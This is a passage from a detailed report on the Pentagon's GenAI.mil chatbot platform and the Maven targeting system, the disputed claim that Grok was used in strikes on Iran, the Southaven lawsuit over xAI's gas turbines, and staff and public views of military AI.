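The argument about a private veto is strongest against a supplier that could interrupt an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not have done this with a model already in use, whereas OpenAI says it runs safety systems that remain under its control. The Pentagon therefore let OpenAI keep more technical control than Anthropic ever had, in return for limits that mostly follow existing law. This suggests that the Pentagon objected most to a private company setting limits that differ from the law's.

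Congress could set that limit itself. As early as April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) set out issues for lawmakers to consider. A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would apply to every supplier and chatbot on GenAI.mil, and elected officials would have written it. It would not address Amodei's point about reliability, because a model may be unable to do even a legal task safely.

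## Are these office tools or weapons?

Judging by the public evidence, the chatbots on GenAI.mil are office tools. The best evidence that American forces have used Grok to help attack people dates from before Grok joined GenAI.mil and concerns the Maven Smart System, a separate program on classified networks. But staff also use GenAI.mil to write military plans, which are harder to call office work than travel forms are, and the Pentagon intends to extend the platform to classified networks.

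### What staff do on GenAI.mil

Most of the tasks that officials and OpenAI described at the launch were clerical, such as filling out travel forms, responding to contracting opportunities and reconciling supply records. These were suggested uses, as staff had barely begun to use the tools. There are fewer accounts of what people have actually done on the platform. Pentagon officials often mention its use for reports to Congress. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the Army's doctrine writers, who produce the manuals on how units should fight, use AI for research and editing, including generating ideas, correcting grammar and analyzing reports from exercises. They started with an Army tool called CamoGPT and have since moved to the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

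The ban on classified material keeps GenAI.mil out of most combat planning. Strike planners need to know where the target is, what defends it and where their own forces are, and the military usually classifies all of that.

OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power, according to Nextgov/FCW. But American forces have already used other large language models in wartime through Maven.

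Some of the Pentagon's language makes the office work sound more warlike than it is. In the December 2025 message that Lopez quoted after the launch, Hegseth told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". A battle rhythm is a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings, briefings and reports, so he was asking people to use the chatbot in their daily routine.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps' operations order

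The hardest case to classify is an operations order, which sets out what units must do, when and with what support. In May 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that commands several divisions, had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete one. According to Military Times, nine writers finished it in six weeks. The Pentagon said the job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

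The order was for an exercise set in the area of Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. Gemini was the only chatbot on GenAI.mil at the time, so the example is not direct evidence about ChatGPT or Grok. Military Times did not report which parts of the order the chatbot wrote. This matters more than the time saved, because an order contains both decisions about how to fight and many pages that put those decisions into a standard format.

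Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, which belongs to the same corps, described this division of labor for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their brigade used AI to help write three operations orders during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and each order took about 23 hours. For one of them, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while other officers added details about intelligence and artillery. Software transcribed the conversation, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft.

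The officers' account shows which steps in writing an order are paperwork. They did not name their tools, so the account is not evidence of what GenAI.mil can do.

| Step | What AI did in the brigade's exercise | Paperwork or a decision about the fight? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order from the headquarters above | Listed tasks, limits and deadlines | Mostly paperwork, though a missed task would change the plan |
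| Working out possible plans, called courses of action | Nothing; officers built them by hand | Decision |
| Writing up the chosen plan | Drafted the order from a transcript | Paperwork, if the draft matches what the planner said |
| Updating timelines and other planning documents after each change | Produced first drafts | Paperwork, though mistakes can reach the troops |
| Testing the plan | Suggested awkward questions for the staff | May influence a decision |
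| Setting the commander's aims, accepting risk, authorizing fire and signing | Nothing | Decision |

The brigade left the decisions to people, but the paperwork still carried risks. The officers found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movements), invented names for other map markings, and some travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers warned that any of these mistakes in a published order could lead troops to fire on their own side. Their section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to trust the drafts.

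Other units have reported a similar split. A commander named Bell, whose unit trained at Fort Polk in April, told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI made writing orders faster but was "not good for developing course of action". But he thought it could help test a plan people had already made. In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's chief logistics officer said AI-written first drafts of operation orders saved her team about five days.

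If the XVIII Airborne Corps worked the same way, it used GenAI.mil as an office tool for a military job. Nobody outside the corps can confirm that it worked this way. The order in the exercise could apparently stay unclassified, but an order for an actual attack would normally be classified, and so too sensitive for GenAI.mil. Staff could still develop a template there and fill in the real details on a classified network.

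### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is much closer to a weapon, because American forces use it to find targets and organize strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a strike can move through the software. Maven first puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user picks a target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. People are supposed to check the labels the AI puts on objects.

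Language models such as Claude and Grok are a later addition. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary English or have them look for patterns in thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, said they can also help develop courses of action, the job the brigade at Fort Polk kept for its officers. An anonymous official at the agency estimated that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster.

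The XVIII Airborne Corps has also used Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 of its people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps has Maven for targeting and has used GenAI.mil for drafting. Readers can easily confuse the two systems when reports refer only to "Pentagon AI".

### Stanley's claim about Grok

On 15 June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, linked Grok to the war with Iran in a sworn declaration. He wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. MSS is the Maven Smart System, and "frontier workflows" presumably means its parts that use advanced AI models. Stanley said this showed how much the "Grok Gov Model", a government version of xAI's chatbot, had improved the efficiency of operations.

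The Debrief (2026), a science and defense news site, printed Stanley's full sentence. He gave the strikes as an example of how the Pentagon uses Grok, but he wrote that Maven's workflows had enabled them and credited Grok with the gain in efficiency. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) simplified this when quoting him, stating that "Grok (through the Department's Maven Smart Systems)" had enabled the strikes.

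News reports varied even more. An AFP story, published by Space War as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, credited Maven with the 2,000 strikes and quoted the praise for Grok separately. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* did the same in its text, but its headline gave Grok a larger role. The Debrief made the strongest claim, that Grok had fired thousands of missiles. Stanley did not say that, and CSIS's description of Maven doesn't suggest that a chatbot can launch a missile.

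Terrill (2026) noted in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley also left out what Grok did during those 96 hours. Stanley wrote that the military used Grok in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Grok could have suggested targets or matched them with aircraft, or it could have summarized intelligence reports for analysts who then chose the targets themselves. Both would fit Stanley's wording, but Grok would have a very different degree of responsibility for the strikes in each case.

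### Whether Grok was in Maven at the time

The timing of the strikes makes the claim harder to accept. Terrill placed them in the first four days of the war, which began at the end of February. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reported the deal only on 23 February. Defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

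Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and CSIS wrote that it had powered Maven's language models "to date". The analysts mentioned the Pentagon's later agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, but could not tell whether any of those companies' models would join Maven. Emil Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems takes so much work. Stanley also wrote in his declaration that the initial certification for classified networks requires "enormous resources".

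At least three explanations could reconcile all this with Stanley's sworn statement. xAI may have got Grok into Maven unusually fast and run it alongside Claude. The 96 hours may have come later in the war, since the sentence The Debrief printed does not give their dates. Or Stanley may have used Maven's results to illustrate what Grok can do, although Claude did some or most of the work. If Terrill's dates are right, the third explanation seems the most likely, because Michael said connecting to the system took a lot of work, and a few days is very little time to do it.

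Stanley had given a different account in May, when his written testimony to the House (Stanley, 2026) credited Maven and another Pentagon system, the War Data Platform, with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. A month later he singled out Grok in connection with 2,000 targets.

By then Stanley had a reason to emphasize Grok. The Justice Department filed his declaration to support its attempt to end a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers near Memphis. He wrote that the military would suffer if xAI lost the computing power it needed to improve Grok, and that argument was stronger if the model seemed important. He was under oath, so he probably didn't invent the example, but he could choose the one most helpful to xAI and leave out Claude's part in it.

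The court had little reason to check his example. Government lawyers argued that the government had an absolute right to dismiss the case and that a judge should not review its reasons. If the judge agreed, nobody would need to establish what Grok had done.

Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the military was using Grok in Maven by mid-June, including for targeting, but weak evidence that Grok made those 2,000 strikes possible. It is no evidence that anyone used the Grok on GenAI.mil to attack Iran, because the Pentagon did not add Grok to that site until 31 August, eleven weeks after he signed. The two versions may share an underlying model, but neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX has said so.

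### How people responded

SpaceX did not immediately answer a request for comment on the court filing, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon in July how it chooses a model for a task, without limiting the question to the strikes on Iran.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had already introduced a bill to leave military decisions that could lead to deaths to human operators. It would also ban the use of AI to govern nuclear weapons, as well as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Debrief quoted her in its report on the declaration, but she made the statement earlier in June, so she was probably responding to military AI in general.

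Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said in March that people were making the decisions. According to SOAA, he said that AI quickly sorted through huge quantities of data and that humans then chose the targets.

Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, were more worried about what that speed does to human judgment. They cited a claim by Cooper's command that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. One person checking them all would have less than four seconds for each. A large team would have longer, but the figure doesn't show how many people checked the targets or what they looked at. Dorsey and Moffett also said that reports of as many as 1,700 civilian deaths by May cast doubt on the idea that AI had made the war more precise. The Debrief did not quote them on how many of those deaths, if any, resulted from an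 AI error.

Their concern applies to Maven whichever company supplies the language model. It would apply to GenAI.mil only if people used the platform to choose targets. The Pentagon did not rule that out when NOTUS asked at the launch, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done it.

### The agreements for classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to bring more AI companies' products onto its IL6 and IL7 networks. IL6 covers information classified as Secret, and IL7 covers more highly classified systems. Good Morning America listed seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Warren counted eight in July, so the Pentagon had presumably added one.

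The Pentagon said the products would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". This description links them to combat much more directly than anything in its releases about ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. An expert told Good Morning America that AI could write the first draft of an intelligence report, or list the planes and artillery in range for a commander and recommend one for a strike.

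The agreements let companies offer AI on classified networks. They do not mean that every company's model is in Maven, or that Maven has become part of GenAI.mil.

| | GenAI.mil | Maven Smart System | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A website with commercial chatbots | Software for intelligence and targeting | Deals to supply AI for classified networks |
| Most sensitive data | Controlled unclassified information (IL5) | Top-secret | Classified (IL6 and IL7) |
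| Typical work | Drafting, summarizing, searching, logistics | Finding targets, comparing weapons, ordering strikes | Combining data and supporting decisions in operations |
| Grok's place | Available since 31 August 2026 | In use by 15 June 2026, according to Stanley | SpaceX is a supplier |

These systems are easy to confuse partly because they share suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google all provide chatbots for GenAI.mil and signed the May agreements. The Pentagon did not limit its earlier contracts with AI companies to office work. When it announced them in 2025, Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, said they would speed up the use of AI in "our warfighting domain" as well as in intelligence and business systems. His office named Maven among the platforms where staff could already use generative models.

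The separation between GenAI.mil and combat planning may also shrink. A Marine Corps guidance page, Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, lists "availability on networks of higher classification" among the planned improvements. There, an officer could enter a real operations order into much the same chat window that colleagues use for travel forms. The current ban on classified material, which does the most to keep GenAI.mil out of combat planning, would not apply to that version. Whether it stayed an office tool would depend on the Pentagon's rules for using it and any limits in the suppliers' contracts.

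### The records that would settle it

Knowing when the 96 hours began and when Grok first ran in Maven would make Stanley's claim much easier to test. If Grok was added after the strikes, it cannot have made them possible. If it was added before, Maven's logs could show how many of the 2,000 targets involved a request to Grok, what staff asked for and what a person did with the answer. The Pentagon evidently keeps some usage data, since Stanley told the court that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day on the top-secret network. He put that at about 1.5 billion words but did not break the total down by model.

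The most useful document about GenAI.mil would be a written policy on whether staff may use the chatbots for targeting, weapons work or intelligence analysis. A count of requests by type of task would show whether staff follow it. The XVIII Airborne Corps could also release the chatbot's first draft of its exercise order next to the final version, with sensitive passages removed. Readers could then see whether the chatbot mostly arranged the officers' ideas or supplied some of its own, and how many errors the nine writers had to fix.

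The Pentagon could publish the policy and the request count. But Maven's logs come from classified networks, so Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general would probably have to examine them in private and release a summary. That would work only if the Pentagon has kept the logs.

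## The link to the Trump administration's push for AI and data centers

GenAI.mil is part of a larger Trump administration program to spread AI through the armed forces, and the Pentagon has presented it that way since it opened. The August launch is connected much more loosely to the administration's support for data centers, mainly through a lawsuit over the power plant for xAI's Colossus 2 data center near Memphis. The government has tried to end that lawsuit, arguing in part that the military uses Grok.

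### GenAI.mil in the administration's plans

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, five months before GenAI.mil opened. It wrote that the United States must "aggressively" adopt AI in its armed forces, for back-office work as well as combat. It also recommended opening federal land to data centers and loosening rules under the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws so that builders could get permits faster. It connected military AI to data center construction by recommending high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies.

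On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order on data center permits, directing the Pentagon to look for suitable sites on military bases and lease land there to developers. Developers could run many kinds of software in these data centers, so having one on a base is not in itself evidence of a link to GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 is a closer link, because it included both GenAI.mil and more computing power. GenAI.mil was one of its seven priority projects. *AI AND THE DOD*, a Substack post by garymarklevin, reproduces what appears to be the Pentagon's announcement. In it, the Pentagon listed GenAI.mil under "Enterprise", next to a project on AI agents for office work. Open Arsenal, a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years", was in a separate group. The Pentagon also promised "a major expansion of AI compute infrastructure",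 meaning more of the chips and data centers that AI runs on.

GenAI.mil does not necessarily need many new data centers. The 57 million prompts the Pentagon reported in May average roughly 340,000 a day, a small load compared with a public chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users. Cameron Stanley's September warning about a shortage of computing power was about AI in general.

### What the launch reports made of it

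Reporters who placed the launch in a larger program mostly linked it to the Pentagon's own adoption of AI. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, quoted Hegseth, who in a December message called GenAI.mil "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". The summary of TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* presented the two chatbots as part of plans to adopt AI technologies. The Free Press Journal listed "AI Acceleration Strategy" among its story's keywords. These descriptions are accurate, but they concern the use of AI, not the construction of data centers.

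In *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*, published when GenAI.mil debuted in December 2025, the technology site 404 Media interpreted the tone of Hegseth's pronouncements as typical of an administration that compares the race to "win" AI to the invention of nuclear weapons. The site also pointed out that the product, which Hegseth had called "the future of American warfare", seemed to be a custom chatbot interface for Gemini.

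### The pollution claims against Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is in South Memphis, Tennessee, and runs Grok. Its electricity comes from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a plant owned by xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech. On 14 April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued both companies under the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of pollution.

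The companies had installed the turbines without permits between August and December 2025, according to the complaint. NAACP (2026) counted 27 turbines and said they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the plant the largest industrial source of these smog-forming gases in the Memphis area. It said they could also emit 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Earthjustice, one of two environmental law organizations representing the NAACP, wrote in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away.

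xAI had expanded the plant to 57 turbines by June, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In October, Earthjustice estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. All these emissions figures describe what the turbines could emit, and actual emissions depend on how much they run.

xAI denies that the turbines have made the air unsafe. It told an appeals court in October that monitoring and modeling showed no violations of air quality standards, and that the government has formally designated the area as meeting the federal limits for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP had said that the area was already failing national smog standards. Both statements could be true if recent readings have exceeded the ozone limit but the formal designation has not changed.

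Some Southaven residents said in a separate class action that almost constant noise from the turbines had disrupted their sleep and lowered the value of their homes, Mississippi Today reported.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The legal dispute is largely about whether turbines mounted on trailers need permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI says it relied on this advice.

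The NAACP's lawyers replied that a turbine on wheels can still be a power plant. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm also noted that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a new rule on turbine emissions that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, which is awkward for the government. That rule falls under a different part of the Clean Air Act from the permits in this case, so the two sides may disagree about how much it matters.

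The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and to stop the turbines until xAI has permits for them. It also wants xAI to pay the US Treasury penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, and 27 would cost about $1.2 billion. Even the larger sum might be bearable against a $20 billion investment, but an order to switch off the turbines would be a bigger threat to the company.

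### The national security argument

On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to let the government join the case and then dismiss it permanently. It attached Stanley's declaration, in which he cited the strikes on Iran and called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to support the request, saying that shutting down the turbines would disrupt the state's economy and that the data centers would create thousands of jobs.

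The government also argued that it did not matter whether the NAACP was right about the permits. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, said the executive branch has the ultimate responsibility for enforcing federal law (Daly and Condon, 2026, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, Associated Press). On this view, the government can end any suit private citizens bring under the Clean Air Act. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, called this "particularly audacious" because the government supposedly based it on constitutional powers. She said the Justice Department was claiming it could dismiss a lawsuit "on any ground and all grounds".

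Greenberg Traurig found another weakness in it. Courts usually let officials choose not to punish a company that has broken a rule. But the EPA and Mississippi had never required the permits, and neither had said that xAI broke a rule and should be let off. If not requiring a permit also counts as a choice about enforcement, citizens could not sue when their suits are most useful.

On 16 June the EPA told the Associated Press that it was not a party to the dispute. Three weeks later the Justice Department said that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, supported the motion too. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) described this as correcting an apparent mistake in the original request.

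Laura Thoms of Earthjustice said the government's intervention had nothing to do with national security and was a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies". Musk's political spending gave some reason to suspect favoritism. He had given more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor, and he was spending heavily on the midterm elections, according to Daly and Condon. The request also came days after SpaceX, xAI's parent company, went public. None of this proves that Musk asked for help, and the administration had its own policy reasons to protect a large data center.

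The security argument has problems even if it was made sincerely. As Terrill reported it, Stanley's concern in June was mainly about later versions of Grok. He did not explain why the military's existing model, which Maven's users reach through a top-secret network, would stop working if turbines in Mississippi stopped running.

xAI made a stronger claim on 12 October. It told the appeals court that if the NAACP got its injunction, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). It added that the military relies on Grok for targeting "in an ongoing military conflict", which it did not name. In the same brief, xAI wrote that the Southaven facilities also support Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The government was therefore defending a data center that supports a model whose maker it had labeled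 a supply-chain risk.

Any shutdown might also be short. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines only until xAI gets permits, and in March Mississippi approved permits for a permanent gas plant on the same site. xAI expected to finish that plant early in 2027. The company told the appeals court that nearly a dozen of the temporary turbines were already gone and that the rest were scheduled for retirement. This weakens both the NAACP's case for urgent help and the government's warning of lasting damage.

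GenAI.mil hardly features in the argument, even after Grok joined the site. By October the government could have mentioned that the chatbot was available to more than 3 million people, but according to Bot Mutiny, xAI emphasized targeting and "active military operations". A delay to that work would probably worry a judge more than a delay to market research.

### The rulings so far

The courts have ruled against the government and xAI at each step since mid-October:

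- **Mid-October 2026:** The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to pause the case. The government had appealed before the district court issued a written decision on its request to join.
- **19 October:** The district court allowed the government to join the case but not to dismiss it. It found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that would give the government that power, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).
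- **23 October:** The government filed a claim against the NAACP inside the same case. It asked the court to declare that the suit cannot go ahead over the government's objection.
- **30 October:** Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the plant is not a "mobile source" and that the turbines are not exempt from permits on that ground.

The 23 October claim led to the most dramatic headline, Moltzen's (2026) *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. The wording is defensible, but the government wanted a declaration about its powers and did not ask the NAACP for money. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the court had also told the EPA to file some kind of pleading. The government used the pleading to repeat that the military depends on Grok, including the claim about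 Iran, and accused the NAACP of threatening "American national, economic, and energy security".

Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown accepted that Mississippi's regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said the court did not have to follow it. The notice may help xAI when the court considers penalties, because the company can say it did what the state told it. Brown also rejected xAI's argument that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, writing that people who bring citizen suits act "on their own behalf, in their own name".

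This distinction matters because the government had relied partly on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about whistleblower suits. In these suits, a private person sues on the government's behalf, so it makes sense that the government can end them.

Neither October ruling required the court to decide how much the military needs Grok. The court could still face that question when it considers the preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues, because judges weigh the public interest before granting one. The court had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August, a week before the GenAI.mil launch, but xAI's October brief described the hearing as still to come. In late November, the newest entry on Earthjustice's page about the case was the 30 October ruling, so the injunction was apparently still undecided.

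### Trump and the conservatives in September 2026

In September, when most coverage of the launch appeared, Trump called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy". He was talking about AI in general, and the Pentagon had already added the two chatbots, so the remark does not explain the launch.

It is also a poor description of what happened in Southaven. According to the NAACP, hundreds of people attended a state hearing about the plant. Residents also sued over noise they could hear from their homes. A federal judge later agreed with the NAACP on the main legal question about the trailers. People can think the country needs Colossus 2 and still accept that its neighbors have ordinary reasons to object.

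Conservative writers disagreed about Trump's position, and Republican politicians had split over data centers before he took it. In December 2025 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed letting local governments refuse large data centers. Tate Reeves, the Republican governor of Mississippi, welcomed xAI to his state and called its project the largest economic development project in the state's history.

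The Southaven case obscures part of this disagreement. xAI argued that states have primary responsibility for air quality, and the Justice Department argued that the president's administration has final authority over enforcement. Both arguments favored the data center because Mississippi's regulator had sided with xAI. If a state wanted to keep a data center out, conservatives would have to choose between the two arguments.

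## What Pentagon users and the American public think

The fullest published account of what Pentagon staff think of GenAI.mil dates from December 2025, when Gemini was the only chatbot on the site. Most of the polls on military AI date from February and March 2026, when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was in the news. No pollster appears to have asked staff or the public about ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government.

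### What staff said in December 2025

A little over a week after the site opened, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) quoted people ranging from an infantry corporal to senior officials. Most wanted anonymity because they lacked permission to talk to the press. DefenseScoop did not say how many people it interviewed, so the article shows the range of opinion among staff but not how common each view was.

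Some staff took the pop-up for a hack. In *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service, Lopez (2025) acknowledged that some employees had wondered whether it was part of a cybersecurity test.

The more lasting complaint was about the lack of guidance. Hegseth had told everyone to start using the site immediately, but staff said the Pentagon had given them no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said the tool had "literally been shoved into our face". Despite the order, he decided not to use it until someone told him which tasks it was for.

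People who already knew the technology had more specific objections. One defense official said that Gemini on GenAI.mil drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn this off, but the official doubted that beginners would know to look for the setting. Google sent DefenseScoop a document about how it curates the material but did not answer detailed questions. The official also said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, the experimental chatbot it was replacing.

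A senior Army official, however, thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had given its staff, partly because its answers read more like natural language. Both officials may have been right, since the Army official was judging the quality of the writing and the other was judging control over sources.

Troops who had tried the tool mostly found it useful but had reservations. The corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered points he had not considered. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans from it, but they lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". Both men warned that the answers could be wrong.

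Several people wanted to know who could read their prompts and whether the suppliers would train models on them. OpenAI has since answered the question about training for ChatGPT Mil, but the Pentagon did not address it for Grok in its launch release.

Others asked who would be to blame if a chatbot made a mistake in a safety assessment for a rifle range or a weather analysis for a drone flight and someone got hurt. The corporal did not want his officers to leave decisions to AI, because human judgment would help him "get home to my wife and kid in wartime".

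### Since ChatGPT and Grok arrived

Reactions from ordinary staff to the two new chatbots are hard to find. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing the day after the launch, drew on the December interviews for users' views. The anonymous official who preferred ChatGPT for working with text spoke on launch day, before most staff could have tried it.

Some of the December complaints may be out of date. In June, Emil Michael said the policies were "written out clearly", according to DefenseScoop. But by then only 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one in 30 of the users he counted.

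The launch gave staff a choice of models, which should please those who disliked Gemini. It did less to address a defense official's complaint in December about "stovepiped commercial products", meaning tools that do not work together, because the site now has products from three suppliers instead of one.

### What "1.7 million onboarded" counts

MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's launch figure counted "unique users". Such a count includes each person once, whether they used the site every day or logged in only once, so it would not fall even if everyone stopped using the site. It also doesn't measure what people used the chatbots for or whether the answers were any good.

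DefenseScoop reported in early February that GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users. By then, Hegseth had ordered staff to use it, and all but one of the military services had made it their preferred AI platform. Some users presumably logged in because their superiors told them to, so the total doesn't measure approval.

Michael's figure of 1.5 million changed meaning as people repeated it. On 22 May, Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reported it as the number of AI users in the whole department, up from 80,000 a year earlier. The Pentagon's figure for GenAI.mil that month was 1.3 million, according to SOAA, so Michael may have also counted users of other AI tools. In June he described the 1.5 million as "using AI every day" and said the 80,000 dated from December. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to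 1.5 million* (2026) then reported that GenAI.mil itself had 1.5 million daily users.

That is almost certainly wrong, because the Pentagon has reported far too few prompts for so many daily users. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, was more cautious. She calculated that about 43% of the department's staff used AI and wrote that "the jury is out" on the quality of their work.

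In September, officials gave counts of near-daily users and of users in a single week, but neither shows how many people chose ChatGPT or Grok over Gemini. The weekly count would also include anyone who asked just one question.

The Pentagon's adoption of AI looks fairly ordinary by civilian standards. In March, 49% of white-collar workers said they were using AI to help do their jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About half of the Pentagon's workforce had used GenAI.mil by August, although many of them do not work at desks.

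### Polls on AI in the military

Several organizations polled Americans on military AI within about a month of Hegseth's February deadline for Anthropic. Morning Consult ran surveys for ITIF, a technology policy think tank (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026), and for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Economist/YouGov (2026) asked who should set limits on AI, and YouGov (2026) published the results by party. Quinnipiac asked about targeting, surveillance and data centers.

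| Poll | Dates and sample in 2026 | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February; 1,976 adults | Concern about AI-controlled weapons that choose and fire on targets without human involvement | 54% very concerned | 63% | 49% |
| Economist/YouGov | 6–9 March; 1,563 adult citizens | Should AI companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | 44% companies, 25% military | 64%, 10% | 24%, 47% |
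| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March; 1,397 adults | "The military using AI to select military targets" | 36% support, 51% oppose | 20%, 72% | 56%, 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | Same poll | "The military using AI in surveillance for security purposes" | 45% support, 44% oppose | 30%, 60% | 61%, 23% |
| Quinnipiac University | Same poll | Building an AI data center in their community | 24% support, 65% oppose | 16%, 78% | 34%, 56% |

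Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more about what the military should be allowed to do with AI than about fully autonomous weapons. Republicans were almost three times as likely as Democrats to support AI target selection, but about half of Republicans were very concerned about fully autonomous weapons. Some people's answers probably depended partly on who was running the military. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 29% of respondents had a favorable view of Hegseth and 43% had an unfavorable one. The war with Iran had also begun only about a week before that poll.

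Views on AI target selection also differed by age. Members of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, opposed it by 69% to 24%, while people born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. The corporal whom DefenseScoop interviewed thought his younger peers were more willing than older leaders to use GenAI.mil. Both can be true, because someone can want AI's help with a memo and still not want it to choose whom to attack.

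Quinnipiac's phrase "select military targets" may not describe what the military does with AI. Michael said in June that people drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help decide when to strike a target a person had chosen. Three days later, Cameron Stanley listed "targeting" among the military's uses of Grok in Maven. The two statements are compatible if "targeting" includes timing strikes. People who oppose AI choosing targets might object less to AI helping to time strikes.

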